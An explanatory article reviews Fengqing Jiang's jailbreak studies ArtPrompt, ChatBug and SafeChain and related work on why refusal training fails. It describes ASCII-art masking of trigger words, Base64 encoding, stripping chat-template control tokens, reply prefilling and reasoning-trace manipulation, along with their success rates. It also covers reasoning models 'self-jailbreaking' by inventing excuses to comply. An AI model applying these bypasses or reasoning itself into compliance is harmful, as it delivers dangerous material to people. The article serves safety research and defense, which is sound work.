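# Fengqing Jiang's research on safety training that fails when the form of the input changes

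## How refusals are trained and why the form of a request matters

Fengqing Jiang is a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington who works on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline requests for harmful help. Jiang is first author of three papers in which models with this training still give harmful answers, each involving text in a form the training probably didn't cover. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced a word that revealed a request as harmful with a picture of that word built from typed characters. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) kept the request the same but altered the hidden formatting around it. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

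Jiang belongs to the university's Network Security Lab. The lab's founding director, Radha Poovendran, is a professor of electrical and computer engineering and Jiang's adviser. According to the University of Washington, Poovendran's research covers wireless network security and adversarial modeling. Zhangchen Xu, a fellow doctoral student, is second author on all three papers. Luyao Niu, a former postdoctoral scholar in the lab, also co-wrote all three and, according to Niu's CV, began mentoring both students in 2022. Bill Yuchen Lin co-wrote ChatBug and SafeChain. Zhen Xiang and Bo Li, who worked at other universities, co-wrote ArtPrompt and SafeChain. ArtPrompt appeared at the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ChatBug appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and then in the AAAI-25 conference proceedings, and SafeChain appeared in the Findings of ACL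 in July 2025.

### From continuing text to refusing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks a token using those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probabilities at each step depend on everything already in the sequence, whether a user typed it or the model produced it.

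Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model continues documents well but makes a poor assistant, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on conversations, using example answers, ratings of competing answers, or both. They format these conversations with a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. The markers are control tokens, and people who use a chatbot through its ordinary window never see them.

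Refusal training uses the same machinery on different examples. The developer shows the model harmful requests together with answers that decline them, or rewards it when raters prefer the answer that declines. Training of this kind raises the probability of the tokens that begin a refusal whenever the preceding text resembles those requests. A refusal is therefore one more continuation, and the model has no separate rulebook to consult. (Companies often add filters that inspect inputs and outputs from outside, but those are different systems.)

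A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), three computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, define the idea more formally in *Jailbroken*. An attacker takes a prompt P that asks for something the model is trained to avoid, and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model's response to P′ is on topic for P.

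### The argument from form

A person reads "How do I bake bread?" and "H-o-w d-o I b-a-k-e b-r-e-a-d?" as the same question, but a model receives a few whole words in the first case and a long run of single letters and hyphens in the second. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about baking, using thousands of examples in ordinary spelling, the model learns to decline questions spelled that way. Whether it also declines the hyphenated version depends on whether it came to associate declining with the subject of baking or with the usual look of sentences about baking. The training examples fit both possibilities, because the subject and the look always occur together in them.

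The general argument runs as follows.

1. A model learns to refuse from examples that share a form, such as plain prose inside the chat template with a short reply after it.
2. Pretraining has taught the same model to process many more forms than those examples contain.
3. The model may therefore act on a harmful request in an unfamiliar form without refusing it.

The conclusion is tentative because refusal training clearly works on more than word-for-word repeats of its examples, and how far it generalizes is an open question. The premise about training examples is also hard to check, since outsiders rarely see the safety data behind commercial models. Wei and colleagues concede that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, where they found that the safety mechanisms of aligned models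 tend to be anchored in the template region of the text. This is what one would expect if training had tied refusals to a constant feature of its examples.

### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* proposes two ways for safety training to fail, and one of them, mismatched generalization, concerns the form of a request. It occurs when an input is "out-of-distribution for a model's safety training data" (unlike the examples in that data) but still within the scope of the model's pretraining corpus. Text too strange for the model to follow does not qualify, and neither does a harmful request in a familiar form.

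Competing objectives occur when an input makes the model's pretraining and instruction-following objectives conflict with its safety objective. The model may then answer a request that its refusal training covers, because something else it learned outweighs that training. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with prompts that tell the model to begin its reply with a particular innocent-looking phrase. Training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. Refusals hardly ever follow such a phrase in pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer the request. In their tests, GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests under this instruction, but only 6% when the required opening was just a greeting. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none in either case.

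Broader safety data should reduce mismatched generalization, at least for the forms it covers. It would not remove competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues trace to what the training optimizes. The method used to train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, penalizes the model for drifting from its pretrained version, so even safety training involves a trade-off between safety and pretraining.

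Their clearest evidence for mismatched generalization comes from Base64, an encoding that makes text look like an unreadable string of characters. They tested three models from spring 2023 on 32 harmful prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labeled the replies by hand.

| Model | Form of the request | Answered on topic | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
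| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers to requests encoded in Base64 because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third of them. The weakness appeared with the capability, as expected under mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself and may make it worse.

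The same figures are also evidence against a strong version of the argument. GPT-4 still refused two thirds of the encoded requests, and Claude more than half, although their safety training probably contained no such requests. Most of the effect required an encoded reply as well. When the experimenters encoded only the request, GPT-4 answered 9% and Claude none. Wei and colleagues infer that the beginning of a model's reply influences whether it refuses. So the form of the reply matters too, which is relevant to reasoning models and to the finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

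The two failure modes also overlap. *Jailbroken* lists requests for an unusual output format under mismatched generalization and requests for an unusual writing style under competing objectives, and its most effective fixed attacks combined both principles. Some of the attacks in ChatBug, in which the user's text begins the model's reply, are also hard to assign to one mode. The two-mode explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, about failures that researchers still understand too little. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates mismatched generalization as a kind of overfitting, in which safety training on limited data makes the model rely on patterns present during training.

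Other languages are a fairly natural test, since there is probably less safety data in Javanese than in English. The results are mixed. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models were often easiest to jailbreak in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the argument. But attacks on xAI's Grok succeeded more often in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%), and English was the least safe language in the data overall. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models with spoken requests. The proprietary systems gave unsafe responses in at most 3.1% of cases, while Voxtral, an open model, reached 28% in Spanish and French, 15 points above its English figure. How much an unfamiliar form weakens refusals evidently varies by developer, perhaps depending on how widely each one spread its safety training.

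### One explanation for three papers

Each of Jiang's papers describes a different gap in earlier safety work. *ArtPrompt* observes that existing techniques presume training text is "solely interpreted by semantics", meaning by what the words mean and not by how the characters are arranged. *ChatBug* is based on the fact that chat templates define rigid formats that "should be followed by LLMs, but not by users". Users can therefore send a model text that departs from the template used in its conversational training. According to *SafeChain*, safety research "usually focuses on short-answer responses", while reasoning models produce long ones.

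These can be read as three instances of one failure, in which refusals hold for the forms in the training examples and weaken outside them. Jiang has not published this interpretation as a single thesis, and the case for it has to come from the experiments.

SafeChain fits this pattern least well. Jiang and colleagues divide the model's response into a reasoning trace, which is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, and the answer itself. "Input format" describes this situation only loosely, because the model writes the trace and the user may have asked in ordinary, undisguised English inside the template. There is some case for stretching the term, since the model generates each token from everything before it and so begins the final answer after a long stretch of reasoning that short refusal examples would not have contained. But the safety failures could also arise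 because later training in long reasoning weakens some of the earlier refusal training.

### Missing refusals and harmful answers

Jailbreak papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that count as answered, but they differ on what counts. The simpler method is to count a reply as a success for the attacker if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. The alternative is to have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the reply is harmful. *ChatBug* reports both figures, with Llama-Guard-2, a model built for such classification, as its judge. *ArtPrompt* also reports both, but under different names and with a stricter threshold. Its judge, GPT-4, rates harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts toward the attack success rate.

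The phrase count and the judge's ratings can differ completely. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran older attacks, including DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction. By the phrase count, GPT-4 refused none of the 50 harmful requests, but the judge gave no reply the top harmfulness rating. The replies went along with the fiction but contained little of use. The phrase count can also overstate refusals. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with GCG, an attack that searches automatically for effective strings of text. By the phrase count, it got past refusal in 30% of cases, but the judge gave 54% of replies the top rating. Presumably some replies contained an apology and supplied the harmful material anyway.

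*SafeChain* checks these methods against human judgment. Its researchers labeled replies from six reasoning models as safe or unsafe, discarded the doubtful ones, and kept 272. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels 70.2% of the time and Llama-Guard 88.2%. Llama-Guard is therefore the better guide to harm, though it is still wrong on roughly one reply in eight.

The argument from form, however, is about whether refusals carry over to new forms, rather than about harm itself. A model that tries to comply and fails has not refused, even if its reply is harmless. *RedVox* separately counts replies that were safe only because the model misunderstood the request, and these came to 9.9% for GPT-realtime-2, the safest system it tested. The "unclear" label in *Jailbroken* serves much the same purpose.

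An attack's measured success can depend heavily on what is counted. ArtPrompt's average success rate across five models is 84% when counting all responses without a refusal, but 52% when counting only extremely harmful ones. When Jiang and colleagues later ran the same attack on Llama-2 for ChatBug, 73.1% of responses contained no refusal, but only 5.77% were judged harmful.

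## Requests drawn in characters and requests outside the chat template

ASCII art consists of pictures made from typed characters. For example, a row of asterisks with a column of asterisks beneath it forms a large letter T. A person recognizes the letter at a glance, but a language model receives the drawing line by line as a sequence of tokens, so the asterisks in the column are far apart in its input. Pretraining data includes some ASCII art because people post it on forums, but refusal training probably contains very little.

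### How well models read drawn letters in 2023

Jiang and colleagues began with a reading test, the Vision-in-Text Challenge (ViTC). One part contains 8,424 drawings of a single letter or digit, in 234 fonts. The other contains 8,000 drawings of sequences of two to four characters, in ten fonts. The model had to name what each drawing showed. GPT-4 did best, correctly naming 25.19% of single characters and 3.26% of sequences. The smallest Llama-2 model correctly named 1.01% of single characters and the largest 10.04%. Giving the models worked examples, or asking them to reason step by step, helped only a little.

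These averages probably understate how well the models could read the drawings used in the attack. Accuracy varied greatly between fonts, and for their main experiments Jiang and colleagues favored fonts that all the tested models read relatively well.

### The ArtPrompt attack

In ArtPrompt, the attacker removes a word likely to trigger a refusal and supplies it as ASCII art, leaving the rest of the request in ordinary English. The model can recover the word by reading the drawing, guessing from the surrounding sentence, or both. In the one full example that Jiang and colleagues print, GPT-4 spelled out the hidden word in its reply and then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

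They tested the attack on five models from 2023 with 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful instructions. The table gives the share of replies that received the judge's top harm score.

| Model | Plain request | ArtPrompt, one font | ArtPrompt, several fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 16% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 6% | 60% | 76% |
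| Llama-2 (7B) | 0% | 14% | 20% |
| Average | 1% | 36% | 52% |

Some of the gain from using several fonts may come from having more attempts. The best of the older attacks, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, averaged 28%. On Llama-2, however, ArtPrompt did worse than both PAIR, which reached 22%, and AutoDAN, an automated search for effective prompts, which reached 36%.

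### Why the drawings worked

Jiang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the models' poor reading of ASCII art. That can't be the whole explanation, because drawings that were harder to read worked worse. When the letters were stacked vertically, average success fell from 36% to 20% with one font and from 52% to 31% with several fonts. Using fonts that all the models read badly also lowered success, to 24% and 38%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that vertical text left the models unsure what the prompt said. The attack evidently depends on the model recovering the word, or at least enough of the meaning to answer.

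An appendix on the number of hidden words points the same way. Hiding two words instead of one raised the average share of replies without a refusal from 73% to 84%, but the share with the top harm score slipped from 36% to 32%. The models differed a good deal:

- GPT-3.5 fell from 72% to 54% on the harm measure, and Gemini from 60% to 44%.
- Claude rose from 20% to 36%, and GPT-4 from 16% to 24%.

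Jiang and colleagues think that the extra gap made requests harder to understand, and that GPT-4 and Claude handled it because they reason better. Combining the one-word and two-word versions gave 48%. Hiding more of a request makes the model refuse less often but also makes it harder for the model to give a useful answer, and the balance depends on the model's ability. Mismatched generalization, in which a model can follow a form of input that its safety training did not cover, would produce roughly this pattern.

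The appendix varies how many words the attacker hides, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare hiding the dangerous word with hiding a harmless one. That comparison would show whether the drawing has to conceal the dangerous word or whether a strange-looking prompt is enough to make the model refuse less often.

In their most informative experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single-character drawings and tested how well it recognized the rest. Its accuracy rose from 10.26% to 71.54%. When they repeated the attack, the share of replies with the top harm score fell only from 72% to 64%, a difference of four replies across 50 requests. They take the drop as a sign that training on such text could reduce the vulnerability, especially if developers included it in pretraining and safety training.

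But the fine-tuning data consisted of drawings and their labels, with no harmful requests or refusals. A model can therefore learn to read a form without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. It is unclear how much more the result shows, because the model was trained on single characters, while the attack uses whole words. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, which may have partly cancelled a real benefit from better reading. The experiment does not show whether refusal examples written in ASCII art would have worked.

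Defenses that screen or alter the prompt had mixed results. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text reduced the attack's average success rate only from 52% to 50%. Splitting words into smaller tokens left the average at 52% and raised the rate against GPT-4 from 32% to 56%. Having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model was the most effective of the three, presumably because paraphrasing breaks up the drawing. It lowered the average to 39% and the rate against Claude from 52% to 8%, but raised the rate against Llama-2 from 20% to 30%.

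### Reading tests since ArtPrompt

Later models read ASCII art better, though still far worse than people do. In *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) had models pick the correct description from four options for pictures that human artists had drawn of objects, animals and people. In a later version of the test that includes models from 2025, GPT-5 chose correctly 55.90% of the time when given the art as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.65%, GPT-4o 43.40% and Claude Opus 4 31.29%. Guessing would give 25%, and human annotators averaged 98.33%. GPT-5 scored 87.81% when given the same art as an image. Jia and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the bottleneck, because it joins neighboring characters into arbitrary chunks and loses their vertical alignment.

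In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar four-choice test, also with text alone, and got higher scores of about 76% for GPT-4o, 61% for GPT-5-mini and 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's scores on the two tests differ by more than 30 points, so neither is a general measure of reading ability. One likely reason for the gap is that Jia and colleagues drew their wrong answers from the same group of concepts as the right one.

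Both tests use pictures, whereas ArtPrompt uses letters. *ArtPerception* (2025) tested letters on open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and found that the models still read them unreliably and that their accuracy depended on the font. Small textual hints often improved accuracy substantially. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

A model that gets better at reading the hidden word could become more or less safe, because it may recognize the request as harmful or become able to answer it. In *SoK*, a review and re-evaluation of attacks and defenses, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a low attack success rate can mean the model failed to carry out the altered request, not that it is safer.

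Maple, Yucel and colleagues raise the same possibility in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). They tested eight open-weight systems for MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, and found that known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the systems were truly robust, that they failed to understand the altered prompts, or that they refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks, regardless of content. A model that refused everything written in ASCII art would score well against ArtPrompt for the last reason, but it would also refuse harmless drawings. MLCommons keeps its set of attacks confidential, so readers cannot tell from the benchmark how well ArtPrompt works today.

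### The chat template as a sequence

ChatBug leaves the harmful request in plain English and changes what surrounds it. Jiang and colleagues write an ordinary one-turn prompt as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ means joining one piece to the next. The message m is the only part the user types. The control token b opens a turn and e closes it, r₁ labels the speaker as the user, and r₂ labels the speaker as the assistant. Since the sequence ends with r₂, the model's next tokens become the assistant's reply.

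In a format mismatch, the attacker replaces or omits control tokens:

x′ = b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′

If every marker is missing, only m remains. In a message overflow, also called prefilling, the markers are all correct but the attacker adds text s after the last one:

x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

Here s is the opening of a reply that agrees to help, and the model continues it as if it had begun the reply itself. Someone running an open model can do both of these things, as can a developer whose provider accepts raw text, but someone using an ordinary chat window can't do either because the service adds the markers.

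### What happens without the markers

Jiang and colleagues tested format mismatch on five models from 2023 and 2024, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. They either removed all the control tokens or replaced the model's template with ChatML, OpenAI's template, or with the simpler template of Vicuna, an open model built on Llama 2. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of replies without a refusal, and the second is the share that the judge model rated harmful.

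| Model | Usual template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 1.3% / 0.2% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 5.6% / 3.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 12.9% / 9.0% | 10.8% / 4.6% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 76.9% | – | 86.2% / 77.7% |

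Llama-3 is the clearest case. Half of its replies were harmful when the markers were missing, but it refused almost every request under two templates that its developer, Meta, did not use for it. Mistral refused more often under the unfamiliar templates than under its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training carries over across templates. These results count against the claim that an unfamiliar form alone defeats refusals.

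Vicuna and GPT-3.5 behaved differently from Llama-2. ChatML raised Vicuna's harmful replies from 3.7% to 37.9%, and Vicuna's template weakened GPT-3.5's refusals about as much as removing the markers altogether. Vocabulary does not explain why Vicuna differed from Llama-2, because the two models share a vocabulary and split the ChatML markers into the same pieces. They were trained differently after pretraining, and Llama-2's safety training may have been more thorough. A foreign template therefore weakened refusals severely in some models, but not in all of them.

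The missing markers may have an effect of their own. A foreign template still indicates that a user has spoken and an assistant should answer. Vicuna's template does this with little more than plain labels for the two speakers, and that was enough for Llama-3. With no markers at all, the input is just a sentence, and the model learned in pretraining to continue sentences. The model may treat the request as the title of a document and write the document. If it learned to refuse in the role of the assistant, nothing in the input now prompts it to refuse.

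This account also fits Vicuna's results without markers, where 90.6% of replies contained no refusal but only 40.4% were harmful. A model that is only continuing text could easily drift off topic, or add more requests instead of answering the one it was given. The account is also consistent with Leong and colleagues' finding that safety mechanisms tend to be anchored in the template region. However, Jiang and colleagues did not test the account directly, and GPT-3.5's failure under a template with clear speaker labels is hard to explain this way.

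They report that removing the markers raised the probability of a particular harmful reply by a factor of 10¹⁰, averaged over 50 requests. But an aligned model gives such a reply a minute probability to begin with, so it may still be unlikely after the increase. The response rates in the table are better evidence.

Plain text continuation and poor generalization can both explain the failure, since text without chat markers is common in pretraining and presumably rare in refusal training. The first explanation suggests that a service can protect the model by always supplying the template, which keeps it responding as an assistant, while the second suggests that the developer needs more varied safety training because refusals are tied to particular markers.

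### Writing the start of the reply

Message overflow was more effective than format mismatch on most of the models where Jiang and colleagues tried both. Between 84.2% and 94.1% of Llama-3's replies were harmful, depending on the opening they supplied for the reply. Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model in early 2024, gave harmful replies in 11.0% to 48.1% of cases. In a separate measurement, the probability of the harmful reply rose as the supplied opening grew from zero to nine tokens.

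An unfamiliar input format explains these results less well, because the request is in plain English and every marker is in its usual place. The unusual part is that the reply has already begun by agreeing. A more specific explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Jiang and colleagues group message overflow with format mismatch because both let a user write parts of the sequence that the template reserves for someone else. Both attacks use that same opening, but they may work for different reasons inside the model.

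Removing the control tokens also raised the share of harmful replies from Llama-2 to requests disguised with ArtPrompt, from 5.77% to 94.0%. Llama-2 could therefore produce the harmful material despite its low harm score under ArtPrompt alone. Adding a fixed opening to the reply instead of removing the tokens raised the share only to 15.77%, although none of the replies contained a refusal.

Access to these methods depends on the provider. In 2024, according to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's own service let users change neither the template nor the start of the reply, but Microsoft's Azure service allowed both for GPT-3.5. Anthropic let developers begin Claude's reply and, in a help page from that period titled *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended doing so to enforce output formats and keep Claude in character.

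Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April release note for developers, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that prefilling either model's reply returns an error, and tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. The change closes this route for those models, whatever Anthropic's reason for it. It does not affect other companies' services, or open-weight models, whose users can write the entire sequence themselves.

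### Training a model against ChatBug

Jiang and colleagues also tried to repair Vicuna, the most vulnerable of the open models on average, with adversarial training, which means fine-tuning a model on attacks paired with the desired response. They put 60% of the AdvBench requests into format-mismatch and message-overflow form and trained Vicuna to answer each with a standard refusal. They kept the other 40% for testing.

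After 20 passes through the training data, no attack succeeded more than 6.4% of the time by either measure. Before training, one version of message overflow had produced harmful replies to 89.4% of requests. A simpler defense, which surrounds the user's message with reminders to behave responsibly, reduced that figure only to 63.3%.

The training lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction following, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a significant loss, roughly the difference between the scores of the largest and smallest Llama-2 chat models, and describe a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Their additional runs make the size of that trade-off uncertain. When they mixed ordinary requests into the training data, one run scored 6.36, above the original model, but a third of replies under ChatML were still harmful. Another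 run, of 20 passes, scored only 5.26, and message overflow still produced harmful replies in as many as 66.0% of cases.

The test requests were new to the model, but the attacks were the ones it had trained on. The model's success therefore shows that refusals can extend to new requests in a form the training covered. It does not show protection against forms the training left out, and the results under ChatML give some reason to doubt it. After five passes in the main experiment, the rate of harmful replies had fallen to 2.6% without control tokens but was still 33.3% under ChatML. In one of the mixed runs, the rate without control tokens fell to zero while the rate under ChatML rose to 79.5%, about twice what it had been before any training. Jiang and colleagues do not specify whether the training examples included ChatML. If they did not, Vicuna learned in that mixed run to refuse in one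 unusual format and became less likely to refuse in another.

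## Refusal in models that reason at length before answering

In its reasoning trace, a model may try one way of solving a math problem, notice an error and try another. The trace and the final answer can each be unsafe. A model may work through a dangerous recipe in its trace and then decline to give it in the answer, but anyone who can read the trace still has the recipe. A harmless trace can also precede a harmful answer, though this happened much less often. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows its trace to users. OpenAI's o-series models did not, so Jiang and colleagues left them out of their tests.

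### Plain and disguised requests

The February 2025 preprint of SafeChain covers 12 reasoning models, and the version published by ACL adds Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues tested the models on StrongReject, a set of 310 plainly worded requests that violate usage policies, and on 250 prompts from WildJailbreak that language models had disguised with tactics learned from real conversations. They classified the responses with Llama-Guard, which had agreed best with the human labels. The table shows the share of responses classified as safe for some of the models. R1-7B and R1-70B are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

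| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| R1 | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| QwQ | 97.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini-Thinking | 89.5% | 53.2% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 76.4% | 46.4% |

The results for QwQ, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, fit the argument that safety training fails when the form of the input changes. QwQ responded safely to nearly all the plain requests but to fewer than two thirds of the disguised ones. However, the smaller R1 models were safer on the disguised requests, and the two sets contain different requests, so the gap does not isolate the effect of disguise.

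Jiang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet only on smaller samples, where it responded safely to 100% of StrongReject prompts and 99.2% of WildJailbreak prompts. A model can evidently reason at length and still refuse reliably, although external filters may have raised the commercial systems' scores.

### Refusals before and after reasoning training

Jiang and colleagues tested whether training in long reasoning weakens refusals by comparing R1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the safety-trained Meta model that DeepSeek tuned to produce R1-70B. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to each request and rated R1-70B's safer in 32.3% of pairs, Llama's safer in 45.7%, and the two tied in 22.0%.

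These figures cover only the 350 pairs left after Jiang and colleagues filtered them with their safety evaluator, and their wording does not make clear whether they kept the flagged pairs or dropped them. They also describe 32.3% as the share of R1-70B's responses that were safe, but it is the share of comparisons that R1-70B won. The result suggests that safety declined but does not show by how much.

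*O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reported only a slight drop in safety after training on long reasoning. Later studies measured the decline more directly and found it to be larger. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, put 1,000 harmful questions to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and to three reasoning models built from it. The original gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them, and the reasoning models to 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested undisguised requests from StrongReject and found attack success rates below 5% before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. Their threshold for harm was fairly low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

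Training on reasoning data can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Yong and Bach tested one such model, s1.1, which was trained on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines the same kind of decline using 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. But its control experiment changed both the source of the data and the tags around the reasoning trace, so it could not isolate the effect of response length or other features of the format. It is therefore unclear whether refusals weakened because the responses took a new form or because further training disturbed what the model had learned.

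R1-7B's low score may partly reflect limited safety training to begin with. DeepSeek built it from a mathematics model rather than a chat model with known refusal training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that the full R1 went through safety training, but that DeepSeek documents none for the smaller models trained on its output.

### Removing, shortening and extending the trace

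Jiang and colleagues then controlled how much the six smaller R1 models reasoned, without retraining them. ZeroThink inserts an empty trace, so the model goes straight to its answer. In LessThink, the inserted trace is a brief statement that little thought is needed. MoreThink makes the model continue each time it would otherwise stop reasoning, up to a limit. The table gives the share of StrongReject responses judged safe.

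| Model | Ordinary trace | Empty trace | Short trace | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

The empty trace also worked best on disguised requests, raising R1-7B's score from 49.6% to 89.2%. The short trace raised it to 64.0%.

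ChatBug motivated ZeroThink's empty trace. Whoever writes the start of the model's turn can influence whether the model refuses. In message overflow, an attacker uses this to defeat refusal, and ZeroThink uses it to restore refusal.

When the reasoning trace is left empty, R1-7B must answer immediately after the request, as in short refusal examples. It then refuses almost everything, so it had learned to refuse from some part of its training. This at first seems to be good evidence that long reasoning is an unfamiliar form.

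However, the scoring exaggerates the gain. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer as one response, and they don't report separate answer scores for the three strategies. An empty trace can't contain unsafe text, so it improves the score even if the answers stay the same. Their breakdown of ordinary responses from the R1 family on StrongReject gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

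| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| Unsafe trace | 22.4% | 34.8% |

Deleting every trace without changing the answers would raise the share of fully safe responses from 41.1% to 63.5%. With an empty trace, the six models scored between 95.2% and 99.7%, so their answers must also have become much safer. The comparison is rough because the first two figures include the full R1, which was not part of the decoding tests. But R1 was the safest model in the family, so excluding it would probably widen the gap.

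All six models became safer on StrongReject when their reasoning traces were extended, even though a longer trace has more room for unsafe text and the scoring counts that text against the model. This result is harder to explain by a change in form. If refusals weakened simply because the answer came after a long stretch of reasoning, a longer stretch should not help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the additional reasoning gives the model a chance to reconsider. In one of their examples, R1-8B begins to list ingredients for a weapon, repeatedly brings up the danger and the law, and finally refuses.

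They also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is weak evidence that length causes harm, since giving instructions usually takes more words than refusing to.

### How a trace leads to compliance or refusal

If the length of a trace does not determine whether a model refuses, its content may. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with four open reasoning models and 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generating five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace. Answers to the same prompt varied a good deal, but much less when they followed the same trace. Refusal therefore depended partly on which trace the model happened to write.

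They then looked for the point in the trace that decided whether the model refused, using the prompts on which the outcome varied most. In R1-8B, it was often the first sentence. On one request about identity theft, the model complied almost completely after one opening, with an average score of 0.98 out of 1 over 15 attempts, but refused every time after another opening with nearly the same meaning. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-7B, which had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually.

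Yong and Bach describe one way a trace can lead to compliance, which they call self-jailbreaking. The model justifies answering by making assumptions that the request doesn't support, for instance that the user is a security professional or that the question is hypothetical. This occurred in 20% to 60% of the successful harmful requests, depending on the model. The models could still recognize harm, and when asked directly, they classified 95–99% of the StrongReject requests as unsafe.

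To test for a causal effect, Yong and Bach stopped each of 102 traces at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. They measured patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to complying and to perceiving harm. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the rewritten sentences changed both by 0.2 or less. When Yong and Bach strengthened the pattern for perceived harm after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often.

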